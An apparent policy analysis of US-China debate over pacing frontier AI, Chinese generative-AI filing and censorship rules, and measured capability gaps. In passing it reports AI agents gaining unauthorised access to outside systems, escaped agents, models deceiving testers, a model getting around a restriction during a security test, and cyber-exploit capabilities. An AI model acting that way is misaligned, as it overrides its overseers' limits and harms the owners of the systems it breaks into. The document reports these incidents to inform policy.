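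American companies have given China plenty of reason to be suspicious. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces their use of the Chinese threat back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence companies then used the same threat to promote military AI. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," says Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America.

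But Zuckerberg was arguing against regulation, while Amodei was asking for it. Anthropic also promised to let evaluators work inside the company and report incidents whether or not its competitors did the same, which is a real burden. On 9 September, with its share sale approaching, it disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, which partly answers Karpf's complaint about companies regulating themselves.

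Some critics also overstated what Amodei wanted. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making the case "to stop open source", and Global Times repeated the remark. In July Amodei had rejected a ban on open-weight models, saying it would not address his most serious national security concerns, but he disputed the claim that such models necessarily make AI safer.

Anthropic's interests are a good reason for outsiders to check its claims, especially about distillation, where it is both a witness and an injured party, but they do not show that the claims are false. Chinese developers of cheap open models have a commercial interest in rejecting them.

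### Would China have a say in the rules?

China Daily compared the proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". This fairly describes Amodei's second step, which only companies in democratic countries can join. His third step includes China, and he wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". He also said the steps need not come strictly in order. If they did, Chinese officials would join only after American companies had settled the standards. Cai Cuihong of Fudan had already rejected such an arrangement in May.

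Verification is a harder problem. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to checking whether companies keep their promises, citing METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, as an example. Chinese developers are unlikely to give American evaluators employee-level access while the minister of state security is warning about foreign spies, and Anthropic would probably be just as reluctant to admit Chinese evaluators. So the step that would do most to build trust among American companies is one of the hardest to extend to China. Fist and colleagues want to develop technical means of verification for parties that distrust each other, which might eventually remove the need for foreign staff inside a laboratory.

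Xi presented Beijing's alternatives at a New Delhi summit of the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. He called for a consensus-based global AI framework and proposed a shared open-source community. The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile* reported both proposals on 14 September. Such a framework would give more countries a voice than Amodei's plan would. But consensus among many governments usually takes years, and Amodei thinks the danger could become serious within a year.

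### Is the danger exaggerated?

Guo may have used "fearmongering" to mean stirring up fear of China, rather than to deny that AI is dangerous. Xiang certainly meant fear of China, since he was complaining about attempts to portray the country's legitimate development as a threat. Liu came closest to doubting the technical warnings. He said technology companies had strong short-term incentives to make AI seem "more powerful, mysterious, and even dangerous" than it was, but he also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

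Amodei's two main worries, escaped agents and AI that speeds up its own development, also appear in version 3.0 of TC260's Governance Framework, which came out on the day Guo spoke. In Global Times that evening, Chen argued that the winner of an AI race would not escape the risks, citing Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's announcement that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cyber capability.

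Amodei's forecast is open to question. He extrapolated from an incident that did little economic damage to a possible takeover of the internet within a year. For that to happen, capability would have to keep growing very quickly while developers made little progress on controlling their models. He presented it as a worry and gave no probability. If the danger is real but comes later than he forecast, governments would still need to prepare but would have more time. Xiang, Xiao and Liu said more about why Amodei gave the warning than about whether it was correct.

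### The summit and the dialogue with two names

The two governments kept discussing AI despite the quarrel. Their negotiators raised it during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington and called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). By the end of the visit on 25 September, Xi and Trump had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a separate channel for AI incidents. These agreements were part of a larger package that included tariff reductions.

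The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House says the two leaders agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. On 26 September, the Chinese foreign ministry said China "respects the US side's wording" and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later, Guo called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

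Trump's preferred name for AI in general, "super intelligence", could mislead people about the agenda, because Zeng uses "superintelligence" to mean a future system. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helped to prepare the summit, said future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are among the dangers that Amodei and TC260 describe, but governments can discuss responses to them without limiting how fast companies build new models.

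The incident channel also needs much more work. The White House did not give a starting date, and InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each country would share. Specialists suggested answers in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Technology analyst Paul Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

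Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an escaped Chinese AI agent entered an American power company's network, Washington might mistake it for a deliberate attack. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place or what it produced.

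### Has China stated its terms?

None of the official statements around the summit sets out terms on which China would accept a limit on frontier AI. Guo said the dialogue should rest on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and that the United Nations should be at the centre of global governance. These principles suggest that China would refuse a limit that applied only to its own companies, but they do not cover how high a limit should be, who would check it, or what would have to happen to export controls.

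The closest Beijing has come to setting a concrete condition is its reported demand at the 2024 Geneva talks that Washington first lift its chip controls. By September 2026 Beijing was willing to talk with the controls still in place, but it may still want them eased before it accepts a limit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like from Beijing's side if Washington also restricted China's access to frontier computing power. The summit's published results do not address her question.

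Fist and colleagues expect a longer American lead to give Washington more leverage over such questions, but it might instead make China less willing to agree, because Chinese strategists already fear a deal that would fix their country in second place. McGuire thinks the present gap also complicates any talks on cooperation, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci points out that Amodei refers to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. That precedent does not clearly support widening the lead first. The two countries signed their first agreements in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up in long-range missiles, and neither had to accept lasting inferiority.

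## Whether regulation has slowed Chinese AI

Amodei wants chip controls to slow Chinese developers. Chen Changsheng and other Chinese advocates of light regulation fear that China's own rules could slow them too. Filing has delayed some chatbots and made more work for their developers. It is much less clear that the rules have made Chinese models less capable, because most of the requirements apply to services offered to the public, while a chip shortage affects training directly.

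### What regulators took out of the 2023 draft

The cyberspace regulator published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments until 10 May. Seven agencies, including the planning agency and the science ministry, issued the final version in July. In several clauses, they replaced a requirement to guarantee a result with a requirement to try to achieve it. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) provides the final text in English.

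| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Unclear whether the rules cover it | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the Chinese public |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
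| Illegal answers | Retrain the model within three months to stop a repeat | Stop the content promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Security assessment and filing | All public services | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Real names required | Clause deleted |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban deleted |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension; no fines |

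The research exemption probably mattered most to developers of frontier models. In English, the draft seems to cover all research and development, but the Chinese sentence can also mean only research and development for a public service, so companies could not be sure which was meant. In *平衡与发展* (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun wrote that the exemption greatly reduced the compliance burden while a company was researching a model. In *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cai and Zhu expected the exemption to help companies that were still testing products or used AI only in their own business.

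The change on training data also removed a serious obstacle. Developers train large models on huge amounts of internet text, and Sun and Zeng say in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that nobody could in practice guarantee the accuracy of all of it. A company that followed the draft literally could hardly have trained a competitive chatbot.

Other changes made less difference than they appear to in the table. Officials read "public opinion" broadly, so companies still have to file ordinary chatbots with regulators. The draft based its real-name rule on the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. Regulators can still impose fines under other laws. Sun and Zeng think inspections became stricter in one respect, because companies now have to give inspectors data and technical help, while the draft required only descriptions.

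Industry seems to have played a large part in the softening. Sun and Zeng link it to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes affiliated with the industry ministry. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The New York Times that some influential technology companies had lobbied successfully while rules were still in draft.

The newspaper's estimate that the draft would have set developers back by months deserves some caution. The newspaper says officials wanted training data to reflect "core socialist values", but the published draft applies that requirement to a model's answers and requires only that the data comply with the Cybersecurity Law and other laws. The delay would therefore have depended on how strictly officials enforced a broad clause. Since the draft never took effect, it shows how much regulation could have slowed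 developers, which may be far more than it actually did.

The final text still placed some limits on training. A company that plans to launch a chatbot must use lawful data and screen its sources as the filing standard requires. Its engineers have to consider these rules before training starts, even though nobody inspects the model until later. Regulators returned to the idea of controlling training data in December 2025, when they proposed in draft rules that companies train humanlike chatbots solely on government-approved information, according to The New York Times.

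### The 70,000 questions

Once the rules were in force, companies had to prepare for the government's tests. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report on these preparations. According to people familiar with the matter, each company had to write 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check whether its model gave safe answers. It also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Operators had to cut off users who asked three improper questions in a row or five in a day.

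A developer could not pass the tests simply by making its chatbot refuse anything political. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report that models should reject no more than 5% of test questions. Engineers therefore had to teach a model to tell a forbidden question from an acceptable one on the same subject. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* describes the regulator also sending auditors to ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and the start-up 01.AI, where they reviewed training data.

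If one reviewer spent a minute checking each answer, 70,000 answers would take almost 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. Ten people could finish in three weeks. Alibaba could easily spare ten people, but a small start-up might not be able to, and it might have to recheck many of the answers after each adjustment to the model.

Technology executives lobbied for easier rules, and regulators simplified the process. The Journal's later investigation, republished by Hindustan Times, reports that companies with good track records could skip the review of their training data. This was part of a wider effort in 2024, when agencies were pressing developers to build Chinese models that could match American ones. After Washington tightened its chip controls in late 2023, the cyberspace regulator also began relaxing its rules for companies that wanted to train models on computers abroad.

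In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the cyberspace regulator, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs, according to Bit Wise. This is some of the best evidence for critics of regulation, because the officials who ran the system accepted that it imposed costs on companies. But neither Zhuang's promise nor the Journal's account shows how much time developers lost.

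DeepSeek's success about nine months after the spring 2024 campaign also doesn't settle whether regulation has slowed Chinese AI. Officials were helping developers with computing power, data and fundraising at the time, so even if government action helped DeepSeek, the timing cannot show that lighter rules made the difference.

The rules did not become lighter in every respect. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the government formalised the chatbot rules it had been working out with AI companies. A chatbot now faces a 2,000-question exam and must refuse at least 95% of prompts designed to produce politically sensitive or subversive answers, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies to bypass the 2,000-question Chinese*. This figure may not be comparable with the earlier 70,000, which was the number of questions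 companies had to prepare. Specialised agencies now coach companies for the exam, which suggests that many find it hard enough to pay for help.

### How many services pass, and how long they wait

The first approvals came about two weeks after the rules took effect, but the delay was longer for some companies, which had already held back their chatbots for months while they waited for the rules. Eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their models to the public in late August 2023, according to Asian Legal Business. Eleven companies reportedly had approval by 4 September.

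By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed filing with the regulator, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The total had passed 700 by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025), and reached 988 by 30 June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

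The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest official count, 1,245 generative AI services filed by 31 October 2026. The regulator completed 133 of these filings in September and October, more than three times the average pace of 2024. Registrations, a lighter process for applications that use an already filed model, are growing even faster. Local offices completed 224 in those two months, up from the 133 that Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported for July and August.

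These numbers make it hard to argue that the filing requirement has stopped Chinese companies from launching products. Officials may be approving more services simply because more companies apply, so the numbers are weaker evidence about whether filing delays launches. A minor chatbot also counts as much as one of DeepSeek's.

In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, about 45% of which had completed filing. This share is not a pass rate, because research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have intended to offer them to the public. One lawyer also told Bit Wise that a company cannot really "fail", since it can keep trying.

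Filing a company's own model takes three to six months, according to *CAC Filing System* (2026), a guide from the compliance consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. The provincial office passes the application to the national regulator, according to a guide from Guangzhou's city government, so two levels of officials may be involved. The separate algorithm filing takes up to 40 working days, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*. Both estimates come from firms with services to sell, and the regulator publishes nothing to check them against.

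In September and October officials completed about 66 filings a month. If each took three to six months, as the longer estimate suggests, they would have had roughly 200 to 400 applications under review at any time. That is plausible for a national system with provincial offices, but it does not confirm the estimate.

There is even less information about costs. When the start-up Zhipu prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations was a substantial burden, and that regulators might not always find it compliant. Companies list almost every conceivable risk when they sell shares, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and The New York Times reports no figure from Zhipu for the cost of compliance. Investors still valued the company at more than $6 billion.

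The burden is probably heavier for newcomers. An established company with a good record can skip a data review, but a new one has had no chance to build that record. A small firm that fine-tunes a model or runs one independently also needs a full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may turn to business customers or launch abroad first.

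No published study appears to estimate how much filing has reduced investment, market entry or the number of model releases. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) call compliance with the censorship rules a "unique and complex challenge", but difficulty alone is not evidence of how many products companies abandoned.

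### Why a late launch need not delay training

For example, a Chinese company might finish training a model on 1 January and file it. If filing takes four months, which is within the range that Tech Jacks Solutions gives, the company can launch its chatbot on 1 May. An American company that finishes an equally good model on 1 January can launch it the same day. China would then appear four months behind by launch date, about the lag that some comparisons find, even though both companies finished equally good models on the same day.

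Because research is exempt, the Chinese company can start training its next model on 2 January, while its first filing is still pending. If training takes six months, that model will be ready at the start of July however long the first filing takes. If each filing takes four months, every launch will be four months late, but the delay won't grow from one model to the next.

China does not require the company to get approval for one model before training the next. If it did, each new model would take ten months instead of six. After three more models the company would be a full year behind, and the gap would keep growing. Filing delays therefore do not prove that regulation slows frontier research, because a company needs the approval only to launch a model.

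Filing can still affect training indirectly. The company loses four months of income and user feedback, and its engineers may have to leave their research to work on the application. If this took a tenth of the research team's time for four months, and progress depended on their labour, the next model would be about twelve days late. For a start-up running out of money, four months without customers could matter far more than the delay to the model.

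The filing delay may not appear in comparisons of open-weight models. The 2023 measures cover services that generate content for the Chinese public and do not mention publishing a model's weights. If a company can publish the weights before its own chatbot clears filing, researchers can test the model straight away, and any lag they find would have to come mostly from causes other than the filing delay.

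### Chips, money and the earlier crackdown

Chips are the most obvious alternative explanation. RAND reported in June 2025 that ByteDance and Baidu were complaining that they had too little computing power. American controls on chipmaking equipment had delayed mass production of Chinese AI chips by years. Developers had trained fewer than ten models on hardware made by Huawei, the leading domestic supplier. The software for Chinese chips was also less mature, so engineers could not easily move their work to those chips.

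Chinese developers have eased the shortage by stockpiling and smuggling American chips and by using data centres from Mexico to Malaysia. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some state-run data centres contained restricted chips, which the authorities had bought from resellers. Beijing's industrial policy, rather than its safety regulation, has made the shortage worse, since RAND finds that the policy has allocated some chips inefficiently.

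Money is a second difference. According to the Journal, private investors put $104 billion into American AI start-ups in the first half of 2025. RAND mentions a Chinese state fund of $8.2 billion for AI start-ups, along with tens of billions of dollars from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project alone was supposed to cost between $100 billion and $500 billion. These figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they don't give a precise ratio, but the gap is large. Export controls also limited what Chinese companies could buy, so more money would have helped them less than it would have helped American companies.

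An earlier kind of regulation may have caused some of the shortage of money. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company linked to Alibaba. Over the next two years they fined several internet companies under antitrust and data laws. These companies were among the most likely funders of AI research, and investors had reason to worry that regulators would penalize others.

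By July 2023 the leadership wanted to restore confidence. Pekingnology described how Premier Li Qiang publicly supported the "platform economy", a common name for the big internet companies, on 12 July, the day before regulators published the final rules on generative AI. The softer AI rules were probably part of the same effort.

If the crackdown reduced investment in AI, government intervention did slow Chinese developers to some extent. But officials were concerned with market power, finance and data, not with dangerous models, so the crackdown is poor evidence against AI safety rules. It does support a related argument for lighter regulation, which is that investors who have seen officials act suddenly and harshly may fear even a mild rule because they don't know how the authorities will enforce it.

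Many of the strongest Chinese models come from companies that file with the regulator, such as DeepSeek, whose service was on the regulator's list by March 2025, according to Xinhua. This is another reason to doubt that filing is the main obstacle, since otherwise the best models might be expected to come from laboratories that never serve the public and so never have to file. Companies usually have more money and computing power than university laboratories, which suggests that these resources matter more than freedom from filing.

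### What developers complain about

The New York Times reported in February 2026 that access to chips had been the main concern of China's AI industry, even after the Trump administration relaxed restrictions on some Nvidia chips. The newspaper described regulation as an additional constraint. Complaints by ByteDance and Baidu about computing power are consistent with this account.

Companies that want to use large models may face similar problems. *北京市人工智能大模型行业应用分析报告*, a Beijing city government report on the use of large models in industry, lists growing demand for computing power as the first obstacle, followed by intellectual property and data privacy, then models' tendency to make things up. Regulation in certain fields appears further down. The order may not be a ranking, and a city government might hesitate to blame regulators, but the list shows that using AI is difficult for reasons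 unrelated to filing.

Public complaints probably understate the burden of regulation. An executive can safely blame Washington for a chip shortage, and the shortage is also a good argument for more state support. It is much riskier to criticise the office that decides whether the company's chatbot can launch. The private lobbying over test questions shows that executives cared about the rules, but not that they would have chosen lighter rules over more chips.

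### Censorship is most of the burden

Nearly all the burden that journalists and lawyers have described comes from controlling what chatbots say. Half the questions a model had to refuse were political, and the filing standard is also mostly about content. The people Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the government's own tests would focus mainly on content, although officials do not publish what they examine.

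None of this evidence measures the cost of testing whether a model can help a hacker, deceive its testers or resist being shut down. A company could drop most of its political test questions and still run all of these safety tests. Critics who cite the 70,000 questions therefore have a good argument against censorship, or against the way China enforces it, but they have not shown that safety testing would hold back frontier developers.

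Safety tests might also slow developers. Testing for dangerous abilities takes skilled researchers and computing power, which is already scarce in China, and a serious result could lead a developer to postpone a release or change its training plans. A rule that stopped training whenever a model crossed a danger threshold could delay the next model in a way that filing does not. China has no such rule, so its experience so far provides no estimate of how much one would slow development.

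Content rules may also affect a model's quality, which launch dates would not show. Excluding foreign websites could leave a model with less knowledge, and training it to avoid political subjects could make it refuse harmless questions about history or law. But these losses might have little effect on its mathematics or programming. Researchers could measure these effects by testing a model before and after its developer trained it to meet the content rules.

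### What data would settle the question

The cyberspace regulator already knows when each company applied, how many rounds of testing followed and when the service passed. It could publish the median wait and the number of withdrawn applications each year without naming any company. Figures from before and after the 2024 changes would show whether the simpler process saved time.

Researchers would also need developers to disclose when they finished training each model and when they began training the next. If developers regularly start training the next model before the previous one clears filing, the rules mainly delay launches. If they often wait for the previous model to be approved, perhaps because they need the income from launching it, the critics have a stronger case.

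Comparing one model's launch dates in different markets would also help. A company might offer a model abroad in March, sell it to Chinese businesses for internal use in April and open it to the Chinese public in July. The gap between the public launch in China and the earlier launches would give a rough estimate of the delay from filing, after allowing for other reasons to launch abroad first, such as translation or marketing.

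Economists could estimate the effect on investment and entry by comparing companies that were allowed to skip the training-data review with similar companies that were not. They would have to account for computing power, because companies with good records are often large and own more chips. Otherwise, they could easily attribute progress to lighter regulation when it came from better hardware.

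## How far behind China is, and whether that changes the risk

Chinese developers trail the leading American ones, and two arguments in the Chinese debate depend on this. Those who want China to speed up say the gap is dangerous, while those who think frontier risks are still distant assume that Chinese models are too weak to cause them. Estimates of the gap in 2026 ranged from about two months, based on one Chinese company's figures, to about eight months.

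### The measurements

Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index. On this index, the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 was on average four months behind the world's leading model, counting back to the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so this lag is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the two countries.

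"Not significantly better" is a standard generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores, and treated an open model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The gap grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, but it performed only about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. The model matched American models only two months older on DeepSeek's own figures.

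CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model gets an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI chose the scores that best fitted all the results, then rescaled them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model had an even chance.

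*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking ability. It puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (Z.ai), did about as well as American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier.

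The testers also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not the leading model even at the time, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range.

| Date | Measured by | Chinese or open model | Subject | Lag |
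|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open model each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |

The two later American results come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November that export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation might cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind.

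### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag vary even for a single model, GLM-5.2. In CAISI's and AISI's tests, it was about four, six or almost seven months behind, depending on the task. A programmer calculated a lag of only 3.4 months from a popular index of mostly public benchmarks (yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

The estimates differ partly because they measure the gap in different ways. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch's index and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It was more than eight months behind if the gap is measured from the release of GPT-5, which it had matched, but five months behind if measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which still scored higher. CAISI uses the first method and Epoch something like the second, so their general results are closer than their respective estimates of eight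 and four months suggest.

The size of the measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and many of these have become too easy to separate the best models. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics contest, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because some testers use outside hosting companies that may run Chinese models badly. CAISI reduced this problem by running the models on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' own scores.

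CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The article contrasts the widening gap that CAISI reports with the fairly steady gap on an independent index. But CAISI's estimates deserve more weight than DeepSeek's figure of two months, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and its later finding on GLM-5.2 was more favourable to China than its finding on DeepSeek.

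A good result in one field can also give a misleading impression of overall ability. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the best American models at designing web pages on the Arena leaderboard, and Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20, and K3 on none. According to the assessment, these results are preliminary and come from a few tests.

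Percentages are even harder to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. On Epoch's index, the average gap was 8 points on scores of about 150, or roughly 5%, but American developers took more than eight months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. American developers sometimes keep their most capable models private for safety or commercial reasons, so the real gap may be wider than outsiders can measure. The comparisons also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which depends on its supply of chips. A country with an equally good model but far fewer chips would have fewer AI agents at work.

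### Eric Xu's case for catching up with the danger

On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's essay, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, cited the gap between American and Chinese AI in response to the American call for slower development. He told reporters in Shanghai that American companies had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, and that they might perceive risks Chinese companies could not. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too. He added that development and risk management had to be balanced.

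The Chinese technology site IT Home reported the remark more bluntly on 7 October. It left out the "may", and its headline said that China's models were weaker and therefore needed to speed up. Xu was speaking for Huawei, not the government, and Huawei would benefit if Chinese developers followed his advice, because they would need more of its computing equipment. Xu said the same day that Huawei could not make enough to meet demand.

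Part of his argument is sensible. Some dangerous behaviour appears only in capable models, so researchers cannot study it properly in weaker ones. Amodei had said something similar about the pause proposed in 2023. A Chinese company that has never seen an agent break out of a test may also find it hard to take the possibility seriously, or to justify devoting scarce computing power to it.

But Chinese developers do not need to speed up to match the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If they stay four to eight months behind, their models would become about as capable as those agents between November 2026 and March 2027. The date could be later, since OpenAI may have been using models more advanced than any it had released. Going faster would leave less time to prepare for the danger, and would add little to what researchers could learn by waiting a few months.

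Researchers can also learn from other people's accidents. The Governance Framework had already described escaped agents and models that deceive their testers, based on reports from the industry. Xu's argument would be stronger if those reports were too vague to help Chinese engineers, but even then, more detailed exchanges with American laboratories would be safer than a faster race.

Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* calls acceleration the wrong answer for both countries. She thinks Chinese systems will probably behave in worrying ways eventually, because Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents and even people without technical training have been keen to try them. She also cites a report that Kimi K3 got around a restriction during a security test. If the report is right, Chinese developers can already study some of the behaviour Xu thought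 might be beyond their models.

AISI considers the gap useful to defenders of computer systems. If they have access to the most advanced closed models, they can find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. But four to seven months is not long for a hospital or water company to replace old software, and some open models are already dangerous to defenders who act slowly. In October, Epoch's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

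### Whether Chinese laboratories are working on self-improvement

A lag of a few months would matter much more if American AI began to improve itself quickly. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, say their models are already speeding up their research. People still choose the projects and check the results, so this falls well short of full recursive self-improvement.

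Kyle Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement but think a runaway acceleration is still far off, because they have limited computing power and progress is slower. He says Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and have therefore concentrated on supply chains and wider use of AI. He asks why China would accept a slowdown if it does not think a crisis is near.

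Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI has argued that China is further along than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for the work. Thorbecke, who reports this argument, does not say which projects Qian means. Qian and Chan agree that Chinese laboratories are pursuing self-improvement, but they disagree about how much weight to give ongoing research relative to the shortage of chips.

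That shortage probably does limit how fast Chinese AI can improve itself. If an AI researcher proposes ten times as many experiments as a human team, a company with no spare chips still can't run more of them. The company can still gain if the AI proposes better experiments or picks the promising ones more reliably. Qian writes in ChinaTalk that the shortage of compute already leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas. But some improvements, such as more efficient training methods, take few chips to find, and Chinese companies have had strong reasons to look for them.

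Even if Chinese companies are right about their own prospects, China would still share the danger from American systems, as Xue Lan and Zeng Yi argue. The government therefore has reason to worry less about Chinese laboratories while they are behind, but not about AI in general.

If AI progress doubled in speed, a country that stayed six months behind would be twice as far behind in capability, so the lag in months would become a poor guide to the gap. Advocates of faster development could reasonably find that alarming. Chinese regulators would still have six months to prepare for each new danger, but the dangers would be greater and come faster.

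### What Chinese developers publish about safety

Zhipu published coding results for GLM-5.2 and claimed that it ranked between two of Anthropic's recent models. According to CAISI, the company published no results on the model's hacking ability, resistance to attacks on agents, or safeguards against harmful requests. Zhipu may have run such tests privately, and one company's release does not show what the whole industry does. But a customer could not have learned from the company whether the model was dangerous.

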